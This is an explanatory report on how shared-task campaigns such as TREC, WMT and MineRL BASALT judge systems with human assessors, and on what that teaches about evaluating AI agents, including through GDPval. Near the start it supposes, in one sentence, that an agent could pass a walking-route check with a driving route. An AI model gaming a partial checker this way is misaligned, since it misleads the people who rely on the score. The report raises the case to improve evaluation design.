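# What shared-task evaluation campaigns teach about judging AI agents on hard-to-specify tasks

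## What is a shared-task campaign, and why compare it with agent evaluation?

In a shared task, or evaluation campaign, many groups run their systems on the same task and the organisers score them all the same way. Researchers have held these campaigns for search engines every year since 1992, at the Text REtrieval Conference (TREC), and for machine translation since the mid-2000s, at the WMT workshops. In both fields the scores depend on human judgments, because nobody has a formula for whether a document answers a question or whether a translation is good.

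Developers of AI agents have run into the same difficulty. An agent is a program, now usually built around a large language model, that carries out a request in many steps using tools such as a web browser or a spreadsheet. Some requests have outcomes that a program can check, such as whether software passes its tests. Many others are hard-to-specify tasks, where people can recognise success but cannot write it down as a scoring rule.

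### Why some tasks need human judges

*EverydayBench* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of 77 everyday requests, gives the example of finding a bag under $75 that suits a full day of backpacking. A program can check the price, but whether the bag is suitable depends on its straps, size and weight, and on the person carrying it. Many bags would do, so a stored list of right answers would mark good choices wrong. The list would also soon be out of date, because prices and stock change.

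One option is to check only what a program can verify, but a partial check can pass a wrong result. *OSWorld 2.0* (2026), a benchmark of long computer tasks, describes a request for the shortest walking route where the checker looks only at the waypoints, so an agent could earn the credit with a driving route. Another option is to drop tasks that are hard to check. *OpenComputer* (2026), which scores agents entirely by program, leaves out 17 tasks because code could not fully verify at least one of their success criteria. This keeps the scoring reproducible but leaves an agent's skill at such tasks unmeasured.

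In *The MineRL BASALT Competition on Learning from Human Feedback*, Shah, Wild and colleagues (2021) proposed a contest with tasks in the video game Minecraft, such as making a waterfall and taking a scenic picture of it. They planned to show people videos of two agents and ask which had done better. They chose human judges because any other measure would probably need a formal specification, and the lack of one is what makes these tasks hard. That argument is weaker now than in 2021, because an LLM judge (a large language model prompted to give the judgment an assessor would give) can also reach a verdict without a formal specification. But someone still has to check whether its verdicts are right, and on a task without a scoring rule there is little to compare them with except human judgments.

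Human judging is slow and expensive. For *GDPval* (2025), a benchmark of professional work, experts compared unlabelled pieces of work from their own occupation, and each comparison took over an hour on average.

Search is a hard task to specify. Users "know it when they see it", as the lecture slides *Test Collections* put it, and they disagree about what is relevant. TREC's working definition leaves the decision to the assessor, the person who judges system output. A document is relevant if it contains any information the assessor would use in compiling a report on the subject. Campaign organizers therefore have more than thirty years of practice in scoring something that nobody can define exactly. The campaigns also left an archive of the results that groups submitted over the years. *TREC* (Voorhees, 2007) describes how researchers went back to those results to test the evaluation itself,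 for instance by checking how far the conclusions shift when the set of relevant documents changes. Agent evaluation has no comparable record yet, which is the main reason to look at this one.

### From Cranfield to TREC and its kin

The method goes back to Cyril Cleverdon, librarian at the College of Aeronautics in Cranfield, England, who ran two projects between 1958 and 1966 on how best to index technical literature. *On the history of evaluation in IR* (Robertson, 2008) describes how the first project scored four rival indexing schemes. Cleverdon's team asked a paper's author what question had prompted the work, and a scheme succeeded if a search on that question retrieved the paper. The team therefore did not have to judge relevance. Earlier experimenters had tried to get a group of judges to agree on relevance and had found it very difficult. Critics objected that the questions were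 unrealistic, that finding one known paper is a poor test, and that the score ignored the irrelevant papers retrieved with it.

For the second project, Cleverdon removed those source papers from the collection and had people judge which of the remaining papers were relevant. Each question had a single judge, and nobody tried to make the judges agree. Scoring an agent against one stored reference answer is roughly what Cleverdon did in the first project, and the objections to that method apply with little change.

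The second project produced a test collection, which is a set of documents, topics and relevance judgments kept together so that later systems can be scored. It held 1,400 documents and, by Voorhees's count, 225 requests. Other groups reused it and built similar ones, but by 1990 the approach had two problems. Research groups made no concerted effort to use the same data or measures, and the collections were so small that operators of commercial search systems doubted the findings would apply to theirs.

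In 1991 the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds research for the US military, asked the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) to build a much bigger collection. *Shared Data and Community Evaluations*, a set of slides by Soboroff, the NIST scientist who manages TREC today, puts the request at around a million documents. NIST offered to run an open workshop as well. The participants would help build the collection, because assessors could look for relevant documents among those the participants' systems found. Twenty-two groups took part in the first TREC in 1992. *The 34th Text REtrieval Conference* (Soboroff and Awad, 2026) reports 73 groups in 2025, down from a peak of 121 in 2011.

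Other campaigns adopted the model. NTCIR, a Japanese series that concentrates on East Asian languages and English, held its first conference in 1999 and its eighteenth in June 2025 (Ruiz-Dolz, 2026, *NTCIR-19 2nd Call for Participation*). CLEF, which covers European languages, grew out of a TREC task on searching across languages and became a separate campaign in 2000. Peters announced it as a collaboration with NIST (*CLEF*).

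WMT brought the format to translation. *Manual and Automatic Evaluation of Machine Translation between European Languages* (Koehn and Monz, 2006) reports on a shared task in which 14 teams translated between English and French, German or Spanish. The organisers had no money to pay assessors, so participants and other volunteers spent about 180 hours judging the translations. The organisers did not give judges translations from their own institutions.

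### One campaign year

A TREC year begins with documents and topics. A topic is one test item, a written statement of what somebody wants to find. It is fuller than the query a person would type. The classic format has a title, a description and a narrative, and makes clear what would count as relevant. At NIST, the assessors, most of whom are retired intelligence analysts, often write the topics themselves. A standard collection has 50 topics and 800,000 to a million documents.

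Groups register, receive the documents and some practice material in the spring, and build their systems. The real topics usually arrive only two to three weeks before the deadline, according to NIST's *How to TREC*. In that time, each group runs its system on the topics and submits the results. A run is the complete output of one system, for example its top 1,000 documents for every topic.

Assessors then judge which documents are relevant to each topic. Nobody can read a million documents for each of 50 topics, and a random sample would contain almost no relevant ones, so NIST uses pooling. The organisers take the top-ranked documents from the participants' runs, usually the first 100 per topic, merge them into one list without duplicates and give the list to an assessor. *Don't Use LLMs to Make Relevance Judgments* (Soboroff, 2024) says that the assessor is the person who invented the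 topic, and that a typical task takes six contractors two to four weeks. The assessors' decisions form the relevance judgments, which are the campaign's answer key. Every document outside the pool is assumed to be not relevant, which is safe only if the pool contains nearly all the relevant documents.

A program turns the judgments into scores. For 2026, NIST's *Call for Participation* gives 30 September as the estimated date for judgments and scores, and 16 to 20 November for the conference. Participants there present their methods, discuss failures and argue about the evaluation itself, and these arguments influence the next year's plans. NIST ranks the runs but names no official winner, and it forbids participants to use the results in advertising.

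After an embargo that gives participants time to publish first, NIST releases the documents, topics, judgments and runs to other researchers. This reuse justifies the expense, because anyone can score new search methods against the existing judgments as often as they like without hiring assessors.

### The measures

Precision is the share of retrieved documents that are relevant, usually counted down to a fixed rank such as the tenth. Recall is the share of all relevant documents that the system retrieved. Average precision takes the precision at the rank of each relevant document, counts zero for each one the system missed, and averages these values. If a topic has two relevant documents and a system ranks them 1 and 3, it scores (1/1 + 2/3)/2, or 0.83. Normalised discounted cumulative gain (nDCG) is for judgments with several grades of relevance. It adds up the grades of the retrieved documents,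 giving less weight to those lower in the list, and divides the total by the score of a perfect ordering. Organisers average each measure over the topics.

Campaign organizers mostly use the scores to rank systems. Researchers compare two such rankings with Kendall's tau. Suppose five systems rank A, B, C, D, E under one set of judgments and A, C, B, D, E under another. Of the ten pairs of systems, nine are in the same order in both rankings and one, B and C, is swapped, so tau is (9 − 1)/10 = 0.8. Tau ranges from 1 for identical rankings to −1 for reversed ones. Every swapped pair lowers tau by the same amount, whether it involves the two best systems or the two worst, and however close the two systems are in quality. Some researchers have therefore proposed versions that give more weight to the top of the ranking.

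Agreement between assessors needs its own measures. One is overlap, the number of documents that both assessors marked relevant divided by the number that at least one of them did. Suppose two assessors read the same 100 documents, each marks 20 as relevant, and 10 documents are on both lists. Their overlap is 10/30, or 0.33, but they gave the same verdict on 80 of the 100 documents because they also both rejected 70.

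Cohen's kappa corrects that second figure for chance agreement. Two people who each mark a fifth of the documents at random would agree on 68 per cent of them (0.2 × 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.68). Kappa is the assessors' agreement above chance as a share of the maximum possible above chance, (0.80 − 0.68)/(1 − 0.68), or about 0.38. It is 1 for full agreement and 0 for chance agreement. The same two people therefore score 0.80, 0.38 or 0.33 depending on the measure, and a statement that assessors "agreed 80 per cent of the time" is hard to interpret without the rate expected by chance.

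Agent evaluations routinely use kappa. Huang and colleagues had two people check whether web pages supported an agent's claims, and kappa was 0.81. When two people scored parts of the finished work against a rubric, a written list of what good work must contain, kappa was 0.64. Agreement was higher on the narrower question, as one would expect.

### What corresponds to what

The vocabulary of search campaigns carries over to agents fairly well, with one weak spot.

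| Search campaign | Agent evaluation | Where the match is loose |
|---|---|---|
| Topic | Task: a written request, with any files or websites it needs | Carrying out a task can change the files or accounts involved |
| Run | The recorded attempts of one agent on all the tasks | The record may hold the agent's steps as well as its results |
| Pool | The attempts that somebody judges | Search systems often return the same document; agents seldom produce the same piece of work |
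| Relevance judgments | A rubric, or verdicts on the attempts | Neither works as a lasting answer key by itself |

The comparison is weakest in the last row. A relevance judgment can be reused when another system returns the same document, but a verdict on an agent's travel plan can't, because the next agent will write a different plan. A rubric can be reused, but somebody has to apply it to every new attempt. TREC has had the same problem since it began to include tasks in which systems write answers instead of listing documents. Soboroff and Awad write that judging those answers takes much labour and leaves no reusable collection, because nobody can match a new answer to one that an assessor has already judged.

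A TREC-style campaign for agents already exists. UniAgent, held with the CIKM conference in Rome in November 2026, had agents handle paperwork at the University of Kassel, a setting its organisers described as suited to "Cranfield-style" evaluation. It had topics, up to five official runs per team, and logs of what each agent did. UniAgent's *Workshop Schedule and Notebook Paper Submissions* explains that the organisers score an agent's solutions only on whether the agent reaches the same decision as the university's staff, because that is the only criterion for which they have an answer key. The organisers grant that usefulness in practice depends on far more, and they collect the logs so that others can study, for example, whether an agent reached the right decision for the right reasons.

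Campaign organisers met four problems that anyone who judges agents will also meet. Assessors disagree about the same output. Judgments collected from one group of systems can put a new system at a disadvantage if its good output is of a kind that no assessor saw, a problem called pooling bias. Groups that test repeatedly on the same public items make gains that do not carry over to new items, which is called leaderboard overfitting. Finally, metric drift occurs when a change in the measure, the judges or the systems shifts the meaning of a score, so a 60 from one year may not be comparable with a 60 from another.

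Programs also took over much of the judging from people in these campaigns. Translation researchers came to rely on automatic metrics such as BLEU, which counts the word sequences that a translation shares with a human one, and researchers in many fields now use LLM judges. TREC now tests such judges in AutoJudge, a track that NIST added for 2026. Participants submit labels from LLM judges before the human assessments are available, and the organisers then rank the judges by how closely they agree with the human assessors.

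## How have people judged agents on tasks without a scoring rule?

MineRL BASALT, the Minecraft contest that Shah, Wild and colleagues proposed, ran as a shared task at NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference, in 2021 and 2022. Each task had a written description and a time limit but no score, so a team could not tell from the game whether its agent was doing well.

In the easiest task, the agent had three minutes to find a cave and stop inside it, without digging down from the surface. In another, it had five minutes to build "a beautiful waterfall" and take a scenic picture, which was the agent's view when it ended the game. A third task was to build an animal pen next to a village house, with a gate and at least two animals of one kind inside. In the hardest task, the agent had twelve minutes to build a house in the style of the village, without harming the village, and then give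 a short tour of the house.

Shah, Wang and colleagues (2022) report in *Retrospective on the 2021 MineRL BASALT Competition on Learning from Human Feedback* that the first year had about 300 registered participants and that ten teams entered agents for all four tasks. As planned, paid judges compared videos of two agents at a time. Both videos in each "match" showed the same task in the same Minecraft world, and the judge could call a draw.

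*BEDD* (Milani, Kanervisto and colleagues, 2023), which released the 2022 judgments as a dataset, points out that when agents are marked one at a time, it is hard to know what mark to give an agent that completes part of a task, or how to keep such marks consistent from one agent to the next. Comparing agents avoids both problems, because a judge can say which of two poor attempts is better without giving either one a mark.

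### From verdicts to ratings

Counting wins does not give a fair ranking, because an agent that won most of its matches may have faced weak opponents. A rating model corrects for this by estimating all the agents' strengths at the same time.

The simplest such model is Bradley–Terry. It gives each agent a strength s, and the probability that A beats B depends only on the difference between their strengths: 1/(1 + e^−(sA − sB)). Equal agents each win half the time. An agent one unit stronger than its opponent wins 73 per cent of their matches, and an agent two units stronger wins 88 per cent. Fitting the model means finding the strengths that make the observed verdicts most probable.

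Suppose A beats B in 30 of 40 matches. The odds are three to one, and the difference in strength is the natural logarithm of 3, or 1.10. If B beats C equally often, B is 1.10 above C, which puts A 2.20 above C. The model then predicts that A would beat C 90 per cent of the time, although no judge has compared them. This saves many comparisons, but it assumes that quality can be measured on a single scale. If judges would prefer C to A, because C is good at what A does badly, no set of strengths can fit all the verdicts.

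Forty matches also leave a lot of doubt. The standard error of the difference is √(1/30 + 1/10), or 0.37, so a 95 per cent interval runs from about 0.4 to 1.8. That corresponds to a true win rate for A between 59 and 86 per cent. Halving the error takes four times as many matches.

BASALT used TrueSkill, a system Microsoft researchers developed to rank video-game players. It keeps two numbers for each agent: a mean μ, the best estimate of its skill, and a standard deviation σ, the uncertainty in that estimate. In the model, an agent's performance in a single match varies around its skill with a fixed standard deviation β. Leaving draws aside, the probability that A beats B is Φ((μA − μB)/√(2β² + σA² + σB²)), where Φ(z) is the share of a standard normal distribution below z.

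After each verdict, the program updates both agents' ratings. With TrueSkill's usual starting values (μ = 25, σ = 8.33, β = 4.17), a single match between two new agents raises the winner's mean to 29.2, lowers the loser's to 20.8, and reduces σ, the uncertainty, to 7.19 for both. An expected win would have moved the means much less. A draw pulls the two means towards each other. Because the program tracks how uncertain each rating is, the organisers can choose the next pair of videos to reduce the uncertainty as much as possible, which they did in 2022. Elo, the older rating system from chess, does not estimate uncertainty, which Milani and colleagues give as one reason for preferring TrueSkill.

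In both models, only the differences between ratings matter. Adding ten points to every agent's rating would leave the predicted win rates unchanged, so a rating describes only where an agent stands in the group that the judges compared.

### What "best" meant in 2021

The organisers computed ratings for each task separately and standardised them before combining them, because the task with the widest spread would have counted most in an average of raw ratings. They used the usual method of subtracting the task's mean from each rating and dividing by the standard deviation, except that they never divided by less than 1 (a rating x became (x − mean)/max(sd, 1)). Without this minimum, chance differences would have become large ones on any task where every agent did about equally badly, because the standard deviation there is tiny.

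These are the results for the top four teams and for the baseline, an agent that the organisers had trained to imitate human players. The last column leaves out the waterfall.

| Team | Cave | Waterfall | Animal pen | House | Average | Average of the other three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| KAIROS | −0.23 | 2.81 | 0.15 | −0.06 | 0.67 | −0.05 |
| obsidian | 1.07 | 0.21 | 1.00 | 0.15 | 0.61 | 0.74 |
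| NotYourRL | 0.44 | 0.13 | 1.59 | 0.03 | 0.55 | 0.69 |
| mina | 0.80 | −0.71 | −0.08 | 0.18 | 0.05 | 0.30 |
| Baseline | −0.26 | −0.43 | −0.04 | −0.12 | −0.21 | −0.14 |

KAIROS won because of its score on the waterfall task, and was barely better than the baseline on the other three. Both obsidian and NotYourRL scored higher than KAIROS on three of the four tasks. If the organisers had averaged each team's place on the four tasks instead of its score, obsidian would have won and KAIROS would have come fourth. KAIROS is the best choice for making waterfalls, but obsidian is probably better for someone who doesn't yet know which of the four tasks will come up. Averaging scores instead favours the agent with the largest total margin over the field.

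The organisers hoped that counting all four tasks would encourage general methods. The obsidian team did use one learning algorithm for all four, with small adjustments for each. KAIROS combined learned navigation with hand-written steps, and used a classifier trained on about 82,000 labelled images to decide when to move to the next step.

The lower limit on the divisor also affected who won, though the final ranking alone does not show this. On the house task, all eleven scores lie between −0.12 and 0.18, with a standard deviation of about 0.09. If the organisers had divided by the actual standard deviation on every task, obsidian would have averaged about 1.3 and KAIROS about 0.5, which would again have put KAIROS fourth. They were right not to do this, because the typical uncertainty of a single rating was about 0.7, so the differences on the house task were noise.

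The final order of the teams was uncertain. If errors of 0.7 on the four tasks are independent, the error of a team's average is about 0.35, and the error on the difference between two averages is about 0.5. The first and third teams were only 0.12 apart, and Shah and colleagues accept that a second round of judging might have reordered the top three. They describe the gap between these teams and the rest as large, but third-placed NotYourRL was 0.50 ahead of mina, which is about the size of the error, so on this rough calculation even third place was uncertain.

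### Draws, and a leaderboard that misled

Much of the uncertainty came from draws. *Towards Solving Fuzzy Tasks with Human Feedback* (Milani, Kanervisto and colleagues, 2023) reports that judges called 80 per cent of the 2021 matches a draw. A draw is evidence that two agents are close, but it doesn't show which is better, so only about two hundred of a thousand comparisons separated one agent from another.

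In 2022 the share of draws fell to between 28 per cent (the cave) and 44 per cent (the animal pen). It is hard to say why, because several things changed at once. The organisers replaced a small pool of contractors with workers from Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid jobs, which they mention as a possible cause. The agents had also improved, since teams could now build on a model that already knew how to move around in Minecraft. The 2022 comparisons also included two expert human players and an agent that acted at random, and their matches against ordinary entries must often have been easy to judge. A lower draw rate is useful whatever the cause, but it does not show that the new judges were more perceptive.

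During the 2021 contest, teams could follow their progress on a public leaderboard, but it used too few comparisons, and the final ranking was completely different. This mattered more than it would on an ordinary benchmark because the teams had no score from the game and found it hard to judge for themselves whether a change had helped. A team that chose its final entry by leaderboard position was choosing largely by chance. Shah and colleagues advise future organisers to make the public ranking accurate or remove it. They also recommend allowing three months for the final judging, having finished theirs about a week before the conference workshop.

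The two years' scores cannot be compared either. GoUp, the winning team of 2022, averaged 0.73, against 0.67 for KAIROS the year before, but ratings are relative to the group being rated, and the group had changed. This report later discusses how organisers can link one year's scores to the next.

### How far from people, and at what cost

The organisers added human players to the 2022 evaluation, which gave the scale an upper reference point. Two experts, who co-wrote the BEDD paper, played the same tasks in the same worlds as the agents, and the judges compared their videos in the same way. The experts averaged 2.17 and 2.43. GoUp's 0.73 was well above the baseline's −0.32 and the random agent's −1.35, but closer to the baseline than to the weaker human. (The competition report's text gives GoUp's overall score as 2.09, which does not match the report's own table.) Without the human scores,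 a reader could have seen that GoUp was comfortably ahead of the second team, at 0.13, but not that all the agents were far below a competent player.

The judges also answered narrower questions, and their answers explain some of the gap. For the waterfall task, they said whether each player had made one, which had picked the better location, which had taken the better picture and which seemed more like a human. GoUp's agent created waterfalls almost as reliably as the experts but was much worse at choosing a location and taking the picture. A program that checked only for a waterfall would have missed this difference.

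The judges could not see how an agent had been built. The organisers wanted to encourage agents that learn from human feedback, but GoUp's solution relied heavily on scripts, including fixed sequences of actions for putting up pillars, walls and doors. KAIROS, in its second year, followed the intended approach closely but scored −0.36, slightly below the baseline. It received one of the separate research prizes instead. The organisers allowed any method because policing this would have taken much extra work, and they used the additional prizes to reward qualities that the ranking could not measure.

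To judge the agents, workers needed more than 10,000 accepted jobs, an acceptance rate of at least 99 per cent, and a pass on a Minecraft quiz. They had to give a written reason of at least 100 characters for each verdict. The organisers read these reasons and threw out 417 answers, about one in eight, after finding duplicated and irrelevant text.

The organisers kept 3,049 comparisons by 65 workers, which took 273 hours in total, or a little over five minutes each. They had expected each comparison to take fifteen minutes and paid workers for that time. They spent $14,849 in total, or nearly $5 per comparison kept. With 17 agents and four tasks, each agent appeared in about 90 comparisons per task.

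Some of this work can be reused. Milani and colleagues published the videos and verdicts in the BASALT dataset, so a researcher with a new agent can have people compare it with the old recordings without repeating the old comparisons. If the new agent needs as many matches as its predecessors had, judging it will take about 360 comparisons, or some 32 hours. A TREC collection, by contrast, lets researchers score a new system without any new judging.

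### Professional work: GDPval

OpenAI's benchmark GDPval applies the same basic method, blind comparison of pairs, to the work of accountants, nurses, lawyers and others. Its 1,320 tasks cover 44 occupations in the nine sectors that contribute most to US gross domestic product. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience built the tasks from their own past work. Each task consists of a request, often with reference files, and the finished product, such as a slide deck, a spreadsheet or a video. The average task takes a professional about seven hours. Other experts reviewed every task at least three times.

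For the published scores, experts ranked the models' work against a human professional's on a subset of 220 tasks. A model's main score is the share of comparisons in which experts judged its work better than the human's or as good. The best model in the original paper, Claude Opus 4.1, scored 47.6 per cent. Counting ties as successes is a little generous, since two equally skilled professionals who tied a tenth of the time would each score 55 per cent against the other.

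In this design, unlike in BASALT, every model is compared with the same opponent, so its score does not depend on which other models took part. But the design needs a lot of expert time. OpenAI took three outputs from each model for each task and had three experts judge each output, for a total of 1,980 comparisons per model. At over an hour each, these would take around 2,000 hours per model, unless experts saved time by judging several models in one sitting. The BASALT judges needed 273 hours for all 17 agents.

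The comparisons were also less blind than the organisers wanted. They removed model names from the files but didn't change the style or content, and *GDPval* lists some of the clues that remained: OpenAI's models often used em dashes, Claude often wrote in the first person, and Grok sometimes called itself Grok. An expert's opinion of AI, or of one company, could therefore have influenced their grading.

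The experts often disagreed. To measure this, OpenAI coded each verdict as 1 if the expert preferred the model's work, 0 if they preferred the human's, and 0.5 for a tie. Agreement between two verdicts was 1 minus the difference between their scores, so a win and a tie counted as half agreement. Average agreement was 70.8 per cent between two experts who judged the same work, and 65.7 per cent between the experts and an experimental LLM judge based on GPT-5.

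The gap between those two figures matters more than it may appear to, because two graders tossing coins would agree half of the time. The experts' agreement was 20.8 points above that level and the automatic grader's was 15.7 points above it, about three quarters as much. Chance agreement is higher still for weak models. If experts reject a model's work nine times in ten, two graders who reject work at random at that rate will agree 82 per cent of the time, which may be part of the reason why OpenAI found the highest agreement on its weakest models. The paper does not use Cohen's kappa, on the ground that the verdicts are ordered scores, but a weighted kappa exists for such scores and would have made these rates easier to interpret.

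The grader was also less reliable on work by OpenAI's strongest models, and the company still recommends that human experts do the grading.

A win rate doesn't measure how badly a model loses. OpenAI therefore showed a second group of experts the cases in which GPT-5 had lost to the human. In 23 per cent of their ratings, these experts thought the model's work was better. Their most common verdict was that the work was acceptable but weaker than the human's. About 29 per cent of the ratings were "bad" or "catastrophic", and about 3 per cent were catastrophic, meaning harmful or dangerously wrong. The catastrophic failures may matter more to an employer than the overall win rate, which counts a dangerous diagnosis and a slightly untidy report as equal losses.

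As in BASALT, the overall winner was not the best at everything. Claude Opus 4.1 did especially well on layout and appearance, while GPT-5 was stronger on accuracy, such as following instructions and calculating correctly. Presentation was also easy to improve. When OpenAI prompted GPT-5 to check its files for formatting errors before handing them in, the model's win rate rose by five percentage points.

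Nobody wrote down what would count as good work, but the requests were detailed, and experts rated 89 per cent of them as well specified. When OpenAI cut the prompts to less than half their length, leaving out details such as where to find the data, GPT-5 did worse because it had trouble working out the missing context. Real clients and managers often leave out context, so the standard scores probably overstate somewhat how well the models would do for them.

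### Where GDPval stands in late 2026

Scores on *GDPval* have risen fast. In December 2025, a review of the benchmark by Aman Arora discussed a win rate of 70.9 per cent, from around the release of GPT-5.2. SiliconANGLE (2026) reported that GPT-5.5 set a record in April 2026, and the news aggregator *LLM Benchmark Watch* gives that model's score as 84.9 per cent.

A score that high may be close to the highest the method can produce. If each pair has a correct verdict and every expert misses it independently and equally often, agreement of 70.8 per cent implies that each expert is wrong about 18 per cent of the time. A model whose work was always better than the human's would then score only about 82 per cent. The real limit is probably higher, because experts should agree more when one piece of work is clearly better, and the agreement figures date from the weaker models of 2025. But differences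 between models in this range may depend as much on the experts as on the work. The paper describes the win rate as having no upper limit, since OpenAI could replace the human's work with that of a stronger model. That would keep the test difficult, but the score would no longer compare models with humans.

OpenAI itself now gives GDPval less prominence. Its September 2026 launch page for *GPT-6 Astra* includes results from several tests of professional work but no GDPval score. Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that tests models independently, still uses the GDPval tasks. It ran them on GPT-6 Astra and found that the model needed 24 turns per task, compared with 60 for Claude Fable 5.1. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking* lists the company's own version, GDPval-AA, as an additional evaluation that does not count towards its main index.

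OpenAI's *The demand for frontier intelligence* (2026) compares GDPval gains with the growth in business customers' use of the company's most capable models. Departments where GPT-5.6 had improved more on the benchmark tended to increase their use faster, with a correlation of 0.34 across 19 departments, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Says Business Requests to Frontier Reasoning Models Tripled in Seven Months* (2026). With so few departments, the 95 per cent interval runs from slightly below zero to about 0.7. The result is compatible with either a useful link between expert judgments and actual demand or no link.

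Critics have also begun to dispute the choice of tasks. In *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) call it a mistake to select fields of work by their share of GDP, because AI's effects are very uneven across the economy. Their rival benchmark leaves out government and real estate and includes chip design, cybersecurity and AI research. This choice is reasonable for following the most advanced models, but it would be a poor one for finding out what AI can do in ordinary office jobs. The same problem appears on a smaller scale in the 2021 BASALT table, where the winner depended on how much weight the waterfall task was given.

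## Does it matter that assessors disagree?

Disagreement between assessors affects the ranking of search systems much less than one would expect. Two assessors who read the same documents often disagree about which are relevant, but replacing one assessor's judgments with the other's barely changes the order of the systems. TREC relies on this finding when it gives each topic to a single assessor. Whether the finding can also be relied on in evaluating agents depends on why it holds for search systems.

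### Early evidence

Disagreement between assessors ended the first attempt to test search systems. Saracevic (2008), in *Effects of Inconsistent Relevance Judgments on Information Retrieval Test Results*, describes how two organisations with rival indexing methods searched the same 15,000 documents for 98 requests in the early 1950s, then each judged which of the retrieved documents were relevant. Even after reconsidering each other's choices, they agreed on only 30.9 per cent. Later experimenters avoided such disputes by using one judge per question, but they could not tell whether a different judge would have produced a different winner.

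Lesk and Salton examined this question in 1968. Eight people wrote 48 queries for a collection of 1,268 abstracts on library science and judged the abstracts for their own queries. Each then judged the abstracts for six queries that other people had written. The two sets of judgments agreed on only about 30 per cent of the relevant abstracts. Lesk and Salton scored three search methods with four answer keys: the query writers' judgments, the other judges' judgments, the abstracts that either accepted, and the abstracts that both accepted. The methods ranked in the same order under all four keys.

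Burgin reached a similar result in 1992 with 100 queries about cystic fibrosis and four sets of judgments. The judges ranged from the researcher who wrote the queries to a medical bibliographer. The sets agreed on 40 per cent. The choice of judges made no noticeable difference to how six ways of representing documents performed on average, but it often mattered on individual queries.

These studies compared few methods, which limits what they can prove. Three methods that differ a lot in quality would keep their order under almost any sensible answer key.

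### Voorhees's 100,000 answer keys

In *Variations in Relevance Judgments and the Measurement of Retrieval Effectiveness*, Voorhees (2000) ran a much harder test with 33 systems from TREC-4. Each topic's author had already judged its whole pool. Two other NIST assessors then judged a sample of the same documents. The sample contained up to 200 documents the author had called relevant and 200 the author had rejected. According to NIST, 14 assessors took part. Voorhees dropped one of the 49 topics because an assessor found nothing relevant to it.

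With three sets of judgments per topic, Voorhees could make a new answer key by picking one assessor at random for each topic. There are 3^48 such keys, or about 8 × 10^22. Voorhees drew 100,000 of them, ranked the systems by mean average precision under each, and compared the rankings using Kendall's tau. Although this is a tiny fraction of the possible keys, 100,000 random draws are enough to estimate a proportion with a standard error of at most 0.0016.

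The assessors agreed poorly. On the re-judged documents, the topic's author had an overlap of 0.42 with the first of the other assessors and 0.49 with the second. These figures overstate their agreement, because the sample included a much larger share of the documents that the author had accepted than of those the author had rejected. *Assessor disagreement and document retrieval depth* (2012), a reanalysis of the same data, estimates overlaps of 0.30 and 0.35 for the full pools. It also estimates that the author and the first assessor would give the same verdict on 91 per cent of the documents, but mostly because both would reject 87 per cent. The first assessor would accept only about half of the documents that the author accepted.

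*26-Sep Voorhees. Variations in relevance judgments and the measurement of retrieval effectiveness* (2013), a student's class notes on Voorhees's paper, quotes an extreme case of disagreement. The assessor who wrote topic 219 marked 133 documents as relevant. One of the two other assessors rejected 78 of them, and the second rejected all 133 and accepted a different document.

Yet the average tau between rankings was 0.938, according to NIST. The 33 systems form 528 pairs, so two rankings ordered about 16 pairs differently on average. Voorhees found similar results with other sets of topics, other measures, and judgments by groups instead of individuals.

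The TREC-4 assessors had similar backgrounds and worked under the same conditions, so they may have shared blind spots. Voorhees therefore repeated the test on TREC-6 with judgments from the University of Waterloo, whose researchers had assessed more than 13,000 documents while preparing their own entry. The overlap between these judgments and those of NIST's assessors was 0.33, and the ranking of 74 systems was again stable.

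This is better evidence than the first experiment because the judges came from another institution and worked differently. But Voorhees left out topics with fewer than five relevant documents. That was reasonable, since average precision is erratic on such topics. If only one document is relevant, moving it from first to second place halves the score. Still, it removed the topics where changing assessors could have affected the results most.

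### Why the ranking survives

A small example shows how so much disagreement can have little effect. Three assessors, P, Q and R, judge the results of systems A and B on three topics. Each figure is A's average precision minus B's, so a positive number means A did better.

| | P | Q | R |
|---|---|---|---|
| Topic 1 | +0.30 | +0.10 | −0.15 |
| Topic 2 | +0.20 | −0.10 | +0.30 |
| Topic 3 | −0.10 | +0.15 | +0.10 |

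On every topic, one of the three assessors puts B ahead. Drawing one assessor per topic gives 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 possible answer keys. If the key uses P for topic 1, Q for topic 2 and R for topic 3, A's margins over B are +0.30, −0.10 and +0.10, which average +0.10. A comes out ahead under 22 of the 27 keys, and B under the other five.

The swap probability of two systems is the share of answer keys that give the less common order, here 5/27, or 0.19. Its maximum is 0.5, when both orders are equally common. B wins a third of the individual verdicts but less than a fifth of the averages over three topics, because to win overall it usually needs assessors who favour B on several topics at once.

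B becomes very unlikely to win as the number of topics grows. With 48 topics of the same kind, B would win under roughly one key in 20,000. But this depends on A's clear lead, which averages 0.09 in the table. If the lead were 0.01 and the assessors disagreed just as much, B would win under about one key in three.

Voorhees, as quoted in the students' class notes, gives further reasons for the stability. Disagreements mostly concern borderline documents, which systems tend to rank below the documents that everyone accepts. Average precision gives the most weight to the top of the list, so a dispute further down changes the score only a little. An answer key that raises one system's score also usually raises the others', so much of the effect cancels out when one compares the systems.

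### Noise and shared bias

Averaging reduces noise, meaning errors that favour A on some topics and B on others, but it doesn't reduce a bias that the assessors share. Suppose system B returns longer documents and P, Q and R all mistake length for thoroughness, which adds 0.10 to B's score on every topic. A's true lead of 0.09 becomes a deficit of 0.01. Adding more topics would only make the evaluators more confident in the wrong order.

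Answer keys made by picking an assessor at random for each topic cannot reveal a bias that all the assessors share, because every key combines the same assessors' judgments. Researchers need a different kind of judge to detect it. Picking separately for each topic also makes the choices independent, whereas in a real campaign one lenient assessor may judge several topics.

*Relevance assessment* (Bailey, Craswell and colleagues, 2008) compared three kinds of judges. "Gold" judges were experts who had written the topics, "silver" judges were experts who had not, and "bronze" judges were neither experts nor topic writers. Agreement between the groups was low. Gold and silver judges still ranked the systems similarly, but bronze judges produced a different ranking. The harmless disagreement in Voorhees's study was between people who were all competent to judge, so its result should not be extended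 to judges who may lack that competence.

The direction of the errors matters too. *Assessor disagreement and document retrieval depth* reports that when Carterette and Soboroff simulated assessors who were too strict or too generous, only the generous ones disrupted the rankings. The reason may be that assessors accept only a small share of the pool, about 8 per cent in the case of the original TREC-4 assessors. An assessor who wrongly rejects one in twenty of those documents removes 0.4 per cent of the pool from the key, while one who wrongly accepts one in twenty of the rest adds 4.6 per cent. More than a third of the documents in the new key are then wrong.

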